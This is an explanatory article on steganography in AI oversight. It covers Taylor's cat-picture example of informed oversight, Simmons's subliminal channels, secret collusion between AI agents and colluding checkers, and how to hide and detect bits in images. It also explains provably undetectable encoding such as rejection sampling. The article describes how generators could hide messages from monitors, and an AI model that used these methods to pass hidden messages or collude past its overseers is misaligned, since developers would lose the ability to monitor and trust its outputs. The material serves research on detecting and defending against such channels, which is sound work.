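# Hidden messages between AI generators and checkers: why a checker without the key cannot detect them

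## The setting: generator, checker, receiver and key

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a picture or a letter, so that only the intended reader knows the message exists. Cryptographers have studied it mathematically since the 1980s. In 2016 it appeared in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, as an objection to a common plan for training them. Under that plan, one system produces outputs and another, which the developers trust, scores them.

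Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, illustrates the objection with cat pictures in *Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment and mathematics. One AI system draws cats. A second system scores the drawings and should give high scores only to pictures with no hidden message. But it cannot tell which pictures those are, so it has to score all cat pictures alike, whether or not they contain a message. This is true even though Taylor assumes that the scoring system is the smarter of the two.

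The *generator* is the system that makes the pictures, and the *checker* is the system that scores them. The *receiver* is whoever can read the hidden message. The *key* is secret information that lets the receiver read the message, and the checker does not have it. A *clean output* is a picture without a hidden message, and an *encoded output* is a picture with one.

Taylor's example is one case of the informed oversight problem, which Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised in blog posts in February and March 2016. (Taylor's text, also on the forum LessWrong as *Informed oversight* by jessicat (2016), reached its present form on 24 March of that year.) Write $U(y)$ for the true worth of an output $y$ and $B(y)$ for the reward that the checker gives it. The generator chooses $y$ to get a high $B(y)$. This is harmless as long as the generator cannot predict where $B$ differs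 from $U$, because its best way to get a high reward is then to do good work. But while choosing $y$, the generator may work out something about it that the checker never does, even if the checker is more capable in general.

Taylor also gives a Sudoku version. The generator solves a puzzle and hands over part of the solution, which is valuable only if it extends to a full solution. The checker can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds do not match the part it was given. A commenter under the Arbital entry pointed out that this case is easier, since the generator can justify its answer by showing the rest, and the checker can reward it for doing so. With cat pictures, there is a short proof that a picture is bad (produce the key and read out the message) but no short proof that a picture is clean. The generator may be the only party able to prove that a picture is bad,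 and it has no reason to do so.

Christiano called the steganography example implausible in itself, and offered it as a sign of a theoretical weakness. A single possible counterexample, however contrived, refutes the general claim that a more capable checker can always reward a less capable generator correctly. Whether AI systems would ever hide messages this way is an empirical question that the 2016 argument leaves open.

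### The prisoners' problem

The roles in this setting predate the AI version. In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described two accomplices in separate cells who want to plan an escape. All their messages pass through the warden, who allows the exchange only if he can read everything in it. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) call the prisoners Alice and Bob, and the warden will put both in solitary confinement if he detects any encrypted message. Alice therefore has to hide the plan in a letter that looks ordinary.

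Anderson and Petitcolas call the story "a ruse". Simmons wanted academics to look at a problem that was then classified. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a protocol in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages had to carry digital signatures that the Soviet side could verify and the American side could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could also carry a hidden message. Even ten hidden bits would have been enough to do damage, because they can identify one silo in 1,000 ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$).

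The simplest case, which Simmons (1985) sets out in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, carries one bit. The party who controls the line, whom Simmons calls the host, holds a decryption key $d$ and decrypts every message before forwarding it. The sender has two encryption keys, $e_1$ and $e_2$, but the host believes there is only one. The two keys turn the same message $m$ into different ciphers that both decrypt to $m$ under $d$. The sender uses $e_1$ to signal a 0 and $e_2$ to signal a 1. The host decrypts the cipher, finds the agreed message, and concludes that nothing is hidden in it, which Simmons remarks is technically true. To recover the bit, the receiver also decrypts the cipher, then encrypts $m$ with each key and sees which result matches the cipher that arrived.

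The hidden bit lies in the choice between two ciphers that are equally acceptable to the host. Simmons called such a channel "subliminal" because it runs in the open and still escapes detection. He went on to show that it need not be narrow: in two signature schemes of the day, the hidden message could be as long as the visible one. (Another cryptographer broke one of the two schemes within a week of the talk. Simmons noted that this removed the most practical implementation and left the idea standing.)

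A request for a cat picture gives the generator the same kind of choice on a much larger scale, because an enormous number of pictures would satisfy it. A generator that can return any of $2^k$ acceptable pictures can in principle signal $k$ bits by its choice, and a checker that only judges whether the result is an acceptable picture of a cat will find nothing wrong.

| Party | Prisoners' problem | Missile count | Cat pictures |
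|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Alice | Soviet sensor at an American site | AI system that draws the cats |
| Checker | The warden | American monitors | AI system that scores the drawings |
| Receiver | Bob | The Soviet Union | An outsider or a later AI system |
| Hidden message | The escape plan | Which silos hold missiles | Anything |

The mapping is now standard in work on large language models, the AI systems that write text. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes a sender, a receiver and an auditor, and identifies the auditor with Simmons's warden. It also notes that the sender and receiver may be the same system, a possibility that is not apparent in the prison story. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers could include something in that reasoning that a monitor cannot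 follow but that the model itself uses a moment later.

### Encryption and watermarking

Encryption hides the meaning of a message, while steganography hides its existence. The difference matters when the existence of secret traffic gives the sender away, as it does for Alice. Anderson and Petitcolas mention cases outside prisons, such as enciphered messages between a soldier and a hostile government, which are incriminating even if nobody can read them. One British police force found that enciphering its radio traffic was not enough, because criminals noticed the encrypted signals nearby and reacted to them. Similarly, a generator that answered a request for a picture of a cat with a block of scrambled data would fail at once, because any checker could detect that the output was not the requested picture. A sender usually encrypts the message and then hides the result, so that what goes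 into the picture already looks like random noise.

Watermarking is easier to confuse with steganography, since both put unseen information into a picture or a sound file. A watermark marks every copy of a work in the same way, to prove ownership or to signal that nobody should copy it. (Marking each customer's copy differently is usually called fingerprinting. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat a story that Margaret Thatcher had ministers' word processors encode their user's identity in the spacing between words, to trace leaks.) A warden defeats Alice just by noticing that a letter carries a message, whereas a pirate has to remove the watermark or make it useless. Everyone involved may already know the watermark is there, and it may even change the file's statistics in ways that are easy to measure. So a watermark that survives cropping and compression may still be easy to detect with a statistical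 test, and its survival is no evidence that a generator could hide a message from a checker.

### Shared keys and public keys

Cryptographers assume that the opponent knows the method and lacks only the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs stated this principle for ciphers in 1883. Anderson and Petitcolas apply it to the prisoners, assuming that the warden knows how Alice hides messages in general and that her safety depends on a secret she and Bob have somehow shared. This assumption is harsh but right for AI. Developers could give the checker information about steganography, so an argument that worked only because the checker lacked that information would be of no interest.

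*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a textbook definition of such a system. It consists of a set of covers $C$ (the innocent-looking objects), a set of messages $M$ no larger than $C$, a set of keys $K$, an embedding function $E$ and a decoding function $D$, such that

$$D(E(c, m, k), k) = m$$

for every cover $c$, message $m$ and key $k$. In words, whoever has the key that the sender used gets the message back. The equation requires only that the message be recoverable, and by itself it does not make the hiding any good. An acrostic, in which the first letters of successive words or sentences spell the message, satisfies it with a key that does nothing, and anyone who thinks of reading the first letters will find the message. Undetectability is a further demand on $E$.

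In the simplest case, Alice and Bob agreed on $k$ before their arrest. Anderson and Petitcolas showed that public-key encryption can replace this prior agreement, which most people in the field had long thought necessary, at least against a capable warden. Bob has a public key, which anybody can use to encrypt messages to him, and a private key, which only he holds and which decrypts them. Alice encrypts her message with Bob's public key and hides the result where anybody can extract it. The warden extracts it too but learns nothing, because the string looks random, and so would a string taken from the same place in an innocent letter. Every possible recipient tries to decrypt the string, and only Bob succeeds. In *Public Key Steganography*, Luis von Ahn and Nicholas Hopper later gave the first protocols of this kind with proofs of security under standard cryptographic assumptions, along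 with a method for two parties to agree on a shared key through innocent-looking messages.

With public keys, the secret that the checker lacks is the receiver's private key, and the generator does not have it either. This changes what an investigator could hope to find. An outsider could publish a public key, and a generator that had come across it could write to the outsider without any earlier contact between them. A search of the generator for a stored secret would then turn up only public information. (It might still turn up the habit of using that information, which is another matter.)

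### Passive and active checkers

A *passive checker* only reads outputs. It may score them, approve them or raise an alarm, but it passes them on unchanged. An *active checker* may also alter outputs before passing them on. Wartime censors were active checkers. Anderson and Petitcolas recount that one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

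A passive checker must notice a message before it can act, but an active checker can spoil one without knowing it exists, as the censor would have done even if the reply had been less careless. If nobody can detect encoded outputs, then passive checkers cannot stop the messages, but how much an active checker can still do remains an open question.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes monitors that read only the messages between AI systems from monitors that also read the systems' internal states and can simulate the systems. The checker in Taylor's example is of the more limited kind, since it sees only the finished picture.

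### Two meanings of "collusion"

Motwani and colleagues call it collusion when AI systems coordinate in ways that depart from the rules their designer intended. They call it secret collusion when the systems do this through hidden channels that look innocuous. People use "collusion" for two arrangements that are easy to confuse because both involve a generator, a checker and a hidden message.

In one case, the checker is honest and works for the people who rely on it, but it lacks the key, and the message passes it on the way to a receiver elsewhere. Examples are Taylor's cat pictures and the opening illustration in Motwani and colleagues, where an AI system passes confidential investment information to a user inside text that an output monitor lets through.

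In the other, the checker is itself the receiver. This *colluding checker* holds the key and works with the generator against the people who rely on its checks. *Emergence of Steganography Between Large Language Models* studies a setting with this structure, a simplified hiring process in which one language model summarises cover letters and another screens the candidates. The summarising model has access to sensitive information. If it hides some of this in a summary, the screening model can act on it while people who read the same summary notice nothing wrong.

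None of this requires AI systems with a taste for intrigue. Motwani and colleagues write a system's objective as $J = g + h$, where $g$ is its main goal (a portfolio's value, say) and $h$ covers the conditions on reaching it (no fraud). Suppose that collusion raises $g$ whether or not anyone finds out, and that $h$ falls only if someone does. Secret collusion then gets the $g$ of open collusion together with the $h$ of honest work, and beats both. Ordinary optimisation could find its way there. (They also rank honest work above open collusion, which needs the further assumption that the punishment outweighs the gain.)

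The argument about detection is the same in both arrangements, because it concerns what anyone without the key can learn from an output, whether that is an honest checker or an employer reading summaries. A colluding checker is worse in practice, though. An honest checker's score is still a sincere judgement of the cat, even if it carries no information about hidden messages, whereas a colluding checker's score may itself be part of the scheme. Developers could have another, honest system inspect what passes between the generator and the checker, but without the key that system would be in the same position as Simmons's warden.

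## Hiding bits in an image, and when simple hiding is detected

The simplest way to hide a message in a picture is to overwrite the part of each pixel that the eye does not notice. A computer usually stores a pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Each number takes eight binary digits, or bits. The first bit is worth 128, the next 64, and so on down to the *low-order bit* (or least significant bit, LSB), which is worth 1. In binary, 100 is 01100100 and 101 is 01100101, so they differ only in the low-order bit.

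The low-order bits of all the pixels form the lowest of the image's eight *bit-planes*. In *LOTA*, a paper on recognising AI-generated images, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show that removing even the three lowest bit-planes has almost no visible effect.

In *low-order-bit replacement*, the sender encrypts a message and writes the result over the low-order bits, one bit per colour value. Here the sender hides the eight encrypted bits 10110010 in three neighbouring pixels:

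| Colour value | Before | Message bit | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1, red | 142 (10001110) | 1 | 143 (10001111) | +1 |
| Pixel 1, green | 97 (01100001) | 0 | 96 (01100000) | −1 |
| Pixel 1, blue | 64 (01000000) | 1 | 65 (01000001) | +1 |
| Pixel 2, red | 143 (10001111) | 1 | 143 (10001111) | 0 |
| Pixel 2, green | 98 (01100010) | 0 | 98 (01100010) | 0 |
| Pixel 2, blue | 65 (01000001) | 0 | 64 (01000000) | −1 |
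| Pixel 3, red | 141 (10001101) | 1 | 141 (10001101) | 0 |
| Pixel 3, green | 96 (01100000) | 0 | 96 (01100000) | 0 |

No value changes by more than one step out of 256, and half of them do not change at all. That share is typical, because encrypted bits look random and about half of them match the bits they replace. The receiver reads the low-order bits in the agreed order and decrypts them with the key.

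A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has three colour values per pixel. One low-order bit from each value gives 3,145,728 bits, or 384 KiB, which is enough for the text of a short novel at one byte per character.

Replacing the low-order bits of a picture with an encrypted message can be detected, although many people believe it can't because the picture looks the same and they assume the message and the bits it replaces both look like noise. The original bits are not always noise. In an overexposed patch of sky, for instance, every value may be 255, so every low-order bit is 1. Replacement turns the patch into a random mixture of 254s and 255s. A person will not notice the change, but a program that displays only the lowest bit-plane will show static where there used to be a solid block.

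### Counting pairs of values

Replacement also leaves a trace in images without such patches. It can turn a 100 into a 101 or a 101 into a 100, but it cannot turn a 101 into a 102, because those numbers differ in more than the last bit. The 256 possible values therefore fall into 128 pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), and replacement can only switch a pixel between the two values in its pair. Fridrich, Goljan and Du (2001), in *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images*, credit Pfitzmann and Westfeld with the test that exploits this.

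Suppose that a clean greyscale photograph has 900 pixels of value 100 and 500 of value 101. If a sender replaces every low-order bit, each of these 1,400 pixels becomes a 100 or a 101 with equal probability. Both counts move towards 700, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1400 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} \approx 18.7$. The clean count of 900 is a long way from what replacement would produce:

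$$\frac{900 - 700}{18.7} \approx 10.7 \text{ standard deviations}$$

An image is suspicious if its pairs are too even. Some pairs in a clean photograph will be even by chance, so the checker combines all of them. It can add up $(a-b)^2/(a+b)$ over the pairs, where $a$ and $b$ are the two counts in a pair. When the low-order bits are random, each pair contributes about 1 on average, while the clean pair in the example contributes 114.

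According to Fridrich and colleagues, the test is very reliable when the checker knows where the message would be, for example if it fills the pixels in order from the top. The test misses a message scattered over random pixels unless the message has nearly as many bits as the image has pixels. For example, if the message occupies a random tenth of the pixels, the expected counts move from 900 and 500 to 880 and 520. These counts are still very uneven, and a checker without the original image cannot know that they were slightly more uneven before.

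### Short and scattered messages

Fridrich and colleagues designed a test for scattered messages. It uses where the values are in the image as well as how often they occur. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so the test measures the roughness of small groups of neighbours, for example by adding up the differences between adjacent pixels. It then flips some of the low-order bits, which exchanges 100 with 101, for example, and measures the roughness again. It also tries a shifted flip, which exchanges 99 with 100 and 101 with 102.

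In a clean photograph the two flips have nearly the same effect. Both tend to make groups rougher, and nothing in the scene depends on whether a brightness value is odd or even. A hidden message breaks this symmetry. In the example below, both flips act on the middle two pixels of a group of four:

| Group | Roughness | After the ordinary flip | After the shifted flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 100, 101, 101, 100 (roughness 2) | 100, 99, 99, 100 (roughness 2) |
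| Encoded: 100, 101, 101, 100 | 2 | 100, 100, 100, 100 (roughness 0) | 100, 102, 102, 100 (roughness 4) |

Only the ordinary flip can undo what the message did to a group. As the message gets longer, the ordinary flip smooths more groups, until it smooths about as many as it roughens. With the shifted flip, roughened groups outnumber smoothed ones by a growing margin. The test can estimate the message's length from the gap between the two flips' results.

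Fridrich and colleagues tried this on a colour photograph of 1024 by 744 pixels, in which three steganography programs of the time had hidden messages filling 5% of the available bits. Such a message should flip about 2.45% of the low-order bits. The estimates were close, ranging from 2.41% to 2.85%, compared with 0.33% or less for the clean photograph. But the estimate also varies between clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixels over 331 clean greyscale images. They concluded that in good photographs and scans their test could not find messages below about 0.005 bits per pixel.

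In a greyscale image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, this limit leaves room for 5,243 bits, or about 655 characters. That is one two-hundredth of what full replacement would carry, but ten bits would have been enough to reveal a silo in Simmons's missile field. The test therefore limits the length of hidden messages but doesn't prevent short ones.

A sender can also avoid the pairs. In *low-order-bit matching*, the sender adds or subtracts 1 at random whenever a pixel's low-order bit differs from the message bit, so a pixel value of 100 is as likely to become 99 as 101. The receiver reads the message as before. Ker (2005), in *Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images* ("steganalysis" is the detection of hidden messages), notes that matching has proved much harder to detect than replacement, and presents better tests for it. One test compares the image with a shrunken copy of itself, which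 roughly substitutes for the missing original.

### Trained detectors

Later detectors use machine learning to find the traces. Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010), in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix*, recorded how the differences between adjacent pixels follow one another and trained a classifier on those statistics. This kind of approach improved detection even of plain replacement, which researchers had already studied for a decade, and Fridrich and Kodovský (2013), in *Steganalysis of LSB Replacement Using Parity-Aware Features*, call the further improvement surprisingly significant. Researchers then used neural networks to find the useful statistics as well. SRNet, introduced in *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019), is a common benchmark.

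Hiding methods improved in the meantime. Modern ones adapt to the image and put more of their changes into busy regions such as fur or foliage, where pixels are hard to predict from their neighbours. An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PENet+*, tested an older and a newer neural detector on three methods for hiding data in JPEG files. They used 19,000 photographs that had played no part in training, together with encoded versions of them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of the older detector (PENet) and of the version of PENet+ with the best average:

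| Hiding method | PENet, 0.2 bits per pixel | PENet+, 0.2 bits per pixel | PENet, 0.4 bits per pixel | PENet+, 0.4 bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nsF5 | 74.5% | 76.0% | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| J-UNIWARD | 57.0% | 84.7% | 77.5% | 93.6% |
| UERD | 57.5% | 79.7% | 77.6% | 88.5% |

Halving the hidden data lowers the newer detector's accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points. On J-UNIWARD at 0.2 bits per pixel, the newer detector is right about 85% of the time, while the older one does little better than guessing. Someone who had only the older detector might have concluded that J-UNIWARD was nearly undetectable at that rate, so a detector's failure is weak evidence that an image contains no hidden data.

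Nobody knows how much better detectors of this kind could become, a question that Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich describe as wide open in *Limits of Data Driven Steganography Detectors*. They study it using artificial images that look realistic but, unlike real photographs, follow a known statistical model, which lets them calculate how well the best possible detector would do.

Accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of clean and encoded images also overstates how well a detector will work when encoded images are rare. Suppose a generator encodes one output in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of encoded outputs but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In 1,000 outputs it will raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be correct.

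A checker that sees many images from the same generator can combine weak evidence. If hiding a message shifts a detector's score by a tenth of a standard deviation per image, one image reveals almost nothing, but the average score over 1,000 independent images shifts by about three times its own standard deviation. Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2025), in *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis*, train a neural network to combine evidence in this way when the number of images and the amount hidden in them vary. A generator that hides messages in every image is easier to catch than one that rarely does, even if each altered image is equally hard to recognise.

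### Unfamiliar hiding methods

All these detectors were trained on examples of the method they were meant to detect. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using eight detectors and twelve methods for hiding either text or a whole second image. Its results are F1-scores, which combine the share of encoded images that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

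With training and test images from the same method and the same collection, the best two detectors averaged above 0.96 for hidden text and above 0.98 for hidden images. This held even for methods that left the picture looking almost perfect. The scores often collapsed when something changed:

- A detector called StegNet scored 0.98 on the method it had trained on, StegFormer, and between 0.01 and 0.06 on three others.
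- Another, SiaStegNet, went from 0.98 on the method HiDDeN to 0.03 or less on the four other methods for hiding text.
- StegNet dropped from 0.99 to 0.03 on a method it had trained on, just because the pictures came from a different collection.

Some combinations scored much higher, between 0.86 and 0.88, on three unfamiliar methods that leave similar traces. The F1-score also depends on the detector's threshold. A score near zero means that the detector classified nearly every encoded image as clean, and a different threshold might have caught some of them.

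The detectors lacked training examples, and more computing power would not have helped. They took half an hour or less to train and most needed about 1.5 milliseconds per image, while one of the hiding methods took 153 hours to train. The detectors may not need many examples. In *StegGNN* (2026), which presents a new hiding method, SRNet passed 95% accuracy after retraining on about 100 pairs of clean and encoded images. The paper treats the need for these pairs as an obstacle for a real adversary, who would have to obtain them somewhere.

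How much this protects a sender depends on what the checker knows. A checker that knows the method, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, can encode as many images as it likes under its own keys and train on them, so the near-perfect scores apply. In practice, though, developers may not know what method a generator has come up with, and a detector trained on published methods could miss it completely.

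Training a hiding method to defeat one detector doesn't ensure that it will defeat a stronger one. *Steganography using a 3-player game* (Yedroudj, Comby and Chaumont, 2020) examined two systems from 2017 and 2018, each made of three neural networks: one hid a message, one extracted it, and one tried to tell encoded images from clean ones. The hiding network learned to defeat the third, yet both systems were "very detectable" to a checker that knew everything except the secret. One of the two was HiDDeN, which SiaStegNet detected easily, as described above. Neither system had a proper key, so they embedded every message in the same way, and the earlier evaluations had used an unsuitable detector.

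### Comparing with the original

A checker that has the original image doesn't need statistics. It subtracts one image from the other, value by value, and any nonzero result is a change. In the eight-value example at the start of this section, it would find four differences. It would find one altered bit among three million just as easily, so keeping the message short or choosing busy regions doesn't help the sender.

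A difference from the original proves that somebody altered the image, not that it contains a message, since resizing or recompressing a picture also changes pixel values. But if the generator's job was to pass a photograph on unchanged, the checker can reject any difference without working out what it means. A careful sender therefore starts from a photograph that nobody else has and destroys the original afterwards.

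A generator that draws a cat from scratch has no original image, so the checker has nothing to subtract from the picture. The checker must instead judge whether the picture fits the distribution of images that the generator produces when it hides nothing.

Crude replacement could still fail this comparison, because the low-order bits of AI-generated images have their own patterns. Wang and colleagues kept only the three lowest bit-planes, selected the patch with the strongest local variation, and trained a network on it to tell photographs from generated images. The network was right 98.9% of the time on average across images from eight generators. Cheng, Gui and Wang (2026), in *RAID*, attribute the difference to the lack of camera sensor noise in generated images, whose low-order bits may also contain traces of the picture's content. They also found that the patterns differ between types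 of generator. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) uses the three lowest bit-planes as a fingerprint to identify which generator made an image.

These three works looked for AI-generated images, not hidden messages, but their results matter here because a generator that fills the low-order bits of its images with encrypted data overwrites part of its own fingerprint. Developers who have enough outputs known to be clean could train a detector to detect this. They should compare images with the generator's own clean outputs rather than with photographs, since an image's low-order bits may look nothing like a photograph's and still be normal for that generator.

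Every test in this section depends on a difference between encoded and clean images, whether in the pair counts, the roughness of small groups or the generator's fingerprint. Overwriting bits creates such differences because it ignores how the bits were distributed before. If a generator instead hid the message by choosing among images it might have produced anyway, without changing their distribution, there would be no difference for these tests to detect.

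## What "undetectable" means, and how encoded outputs can match clean ones

A checker looking for a hidden message has to decide whether an output came from the distribution of clean outputs or the distribution of encoded ones. Statisticians call this a hypothesis test, and *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) built one of the two standard definitions of undetectability on it.

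A *test* is any rule that flags some outputs and passes the rest. It can go wrong by flagging a clean output (a false alarm) or by passing an encoded one (a miss). The *distinguishing advantage* takes both errors into account:

$$\text{advantage} = \Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{encoded}] - \Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{clean}]$$

A test that flags 30% of encoded outputs and 30% of clean ones has an advantage of zero and is useless. A test that never errs has an advantage of 1. (Some papers report half this number, because they measure how far the checker's success rate on an even mixture of clean and encoded outputs exceeds 50%.)

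Suppose that one bit of a generator's output is 1 in half of its clean outputs and in 60% of its encoded ones. A checker that sees a single output can do no better than flag it when the bit is 1, which gives an advantage of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. In general, the best advantage that any test can reach on one output $x$ is

$$\tfrac12 \sum_x \left| P_{\text{clean}}(x) - P_{\text{encoded}}(x) \right|$$

which here is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. On an even mixture this checker would be right 55% of the time. But the advantage grows if the generator hides something in every output and the checker can count the 1s over many of them:

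| Outputs seen | Flag if the number of 1s is at least | Clean series flagged | Encoded series flagged | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 6 | 37.7% | 63.3% | 0.256 |
| 100 | 55 | 18.4% | 86.9% | 0.685 |
| 1,000 | 551 | 0.07% | 99.93% | 0.999 |

A checker with only a small advantage on each output may therefore still detect encoding by a generator that produces thousands. In a case like this one, the number of outputs the checker needs grows with the inverse square of its advantage, so with an advantage of one in a million it would need about a trillion. A useful definition of "undetectable" must require an advantage of zero, or one so small that nobody could collect enough outputs to detect the encoding.

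### Relative entropy and perfect undetectability

Cachin measures the distance between the two distributions by their *relative entropy*:

$$D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{encoded}}) = \sum_x P_{\text{clean}}(x) \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(x)}{P_{\text{encoded}}(x)}$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the bit in the example it is

$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.6} \approx 0.029 \text{ bits}$$

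Relative entropy is less intuitive than the advantage but easier to work with, because it adds up over independent outputs. At 0.029 bits each, 1,000 outputs give 29 bits. It also determines how quickly detection improves with more outputs. If the checker fixes the false-alarm rate it will tolerate, then in the long run the best test's rate of missing an encoded series halves with every 34 additional outputs (1/0.029).

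Cachin calls a system $\varepsilon$-secure if the relative entropy is at most $\varepsilon$, and derives limits on the checker's errors from $\varepsilon$. For example, a checker that must never accuse an innocent sender misses an encoded output with probability at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ bits it misses at least 93% of encoded outputs.

If the relative entropy is zero, the message is *perfectly undetectable*. Every test then flags encoded outputs exactly as often as clean ones, no matter how much computing power it uses or how many outputs it examines. In the early systems that met this condition, the share of bits that could be hidden shrank toward zero as the outputs grew longer. But Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, proved that this share can stay constant, at least when the parts of the output are statistically independent of one another.

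Everything here depends on what counts as clean. Cachin points out that if innocent messages were strings of random bits, a message encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message and never reused) would be perfectly undetectable by this definition, yet no warden would let prisoners use such encryption. So the mathematics is only as good as its model of innocent behaviour. For photographs and human writing nobody has an exact model. A generative model is different, because it draws its outputs from a distribution that a computer can sample at will. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *SparSamp*, describe the resulting change of aim: recent methods try to match what an AI system normally produces, and no longer what a camera or a person would have produced. (For text, a checker may not know what the system would normally have written, which makes its position worse.)

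The distributions also have to match given everything else the checker knows. Cachin's prisoners must allow for the news and the weather, since a letter about sunshine looks odd in a storm. A checker usually knows the request the generator received. If the request was for a black cat, the encoded pictures have to match clean pictures of black cats, not just the generator's pictures in general.

### Computational undetectability

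For perfect undetectability, the generator and receiver need a key roughly as long as everything they will ever hide. With a shorter key, a checker with unlimited computing power could try every possible key and see whether one of them turns the outputs into a sensible message. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and trying a trillion of them per second would take around $10^{19}$ years. No real checker will do this, but perfect undetectability must hold even against an unlimited one. That rules out public keys, because an unlimited checker could work out the receiver's private key from the public one. *Public Key Steganography* therefore relies on a definition that limits the checker's computing power.

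Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, supplied that kind of definition for shared keys. They describe detection as a game for the warden, who is a passive checker:

1. The warden draws as many clean outputs as it likes.
2. It then queries a mystery source, and with each query it names a message to hide. The source is either the encoder, which has a random key and hides the message, or a sampler that ignores the message and returns clean outputs of the same length.
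3. The warden guesses which of the two it has been querying.

The warden's advantage is the difference between how often it guesses "encoder" when facing the encoder and when facing the sampler. The method is *computationally undetectable* if every warden that runs in feasible time has a negligible advantage. "Feasible" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length $k$. "Negligible" means the advantage eventually drops below $1/k$, $1/k^2$, and every other fixed power of $1/k$ as the key gets longer.

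The rules favor the warden, which picks the hidden messages, so an encoder that is safe only for some messages loses. In the journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009) also let the warden know the encoding method, the history of earlier outputs and the exact probability of every clean output. The warden lacks only the key and the type of source. An encoder that goes undetected in this game will also go undetected by a real checker with less information, provided the encoder can sample clean outputs as the game assumes.

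The journal version also shows that such encoders exist if and only if the sender can sample clean outputs and one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of ordinary cryptography also depends on them. If this kind of hiding were impossible, secure shared-key encryption for long messages would be impossible too.

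### Unreadable and unremovable messages

Undetectability is a stronger property than the unreadability that encryption alone provides. A checker that could read a message would know it existed, so a message that passes the warden's game is also unreadable.

An undetectable message may still be very easy to destroy. In the method described next, changing a single pixel can make the hidden bit random. Hopper and colleagues call resistance to removal "robustness" and define it separately, in terms of how much the active checker may alter.

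### Rejection sampling

Low-order-bit replacement fails because it starts with one image and then changes it. Cachin suggests that the sender instead keep a set of images that look the same to the eye and always send a random one, whether or not there is anything to hide. A warden then learns nothing from which image it sees, even if it knows the whole set. To hide a message, the sender must let it influence the choice without making any image more or less likely.

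*Rejection sampling* does this by drawing clean outputs and discarding the ones that do not fit. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2017), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective*, trace the idea to Ross Anderson, and Hopper and colleagues describe their own contribution as the proof of security. In the simplest version, a function $f$ splits all possible images into two halves by assigning each image a 0 or a 1. The generator and receiver share a secret random bit, and the generator flips its message bit if the secret bit is 1. The result is a *masked bit*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message is. The generator then draws images in its usual way until it gets one that $f$ assigns the same value as the masked bit, and outputs that image. The receiver applies $f$ to the image to get the masked bit, then flips it back if the secret bit is 1.

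Suppose that a request has eight acceptable images, A to H, and that a clean generator produces each with probability 1/8. The function $f$ puts four images in each half:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $f$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability when clean | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Encoded, masked bit 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
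| Encoded, masked bit 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Encoded, overall | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The last row is the average of the two rows above it, since each masked bit has probability 1/2. For every image,

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac18$$

Encoded and clean outputs have exactly the same distribution, so the relative entropy between them is zero. Each half of the images must have a total probability of 1/2, but the individual images need not be equally likely. The mask is also essential, because without it a generator sending a long run of zeros would produce only A, D, F and G.

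If the split is uneven, encoded outputs no longer match clean ones. Suppose that six of ten equally likely images have the value 0 and four have the value 1. The masked bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each of the six images now appears with probability 1/12 instead of 1/10, and each of the four with probability 1/8. A test that flags the four images will flag 50% of encoded outputs and 40% of clean ones. Its advantage is 0.1, as in the first example, and several hundred images would again be enough to expose the generator.

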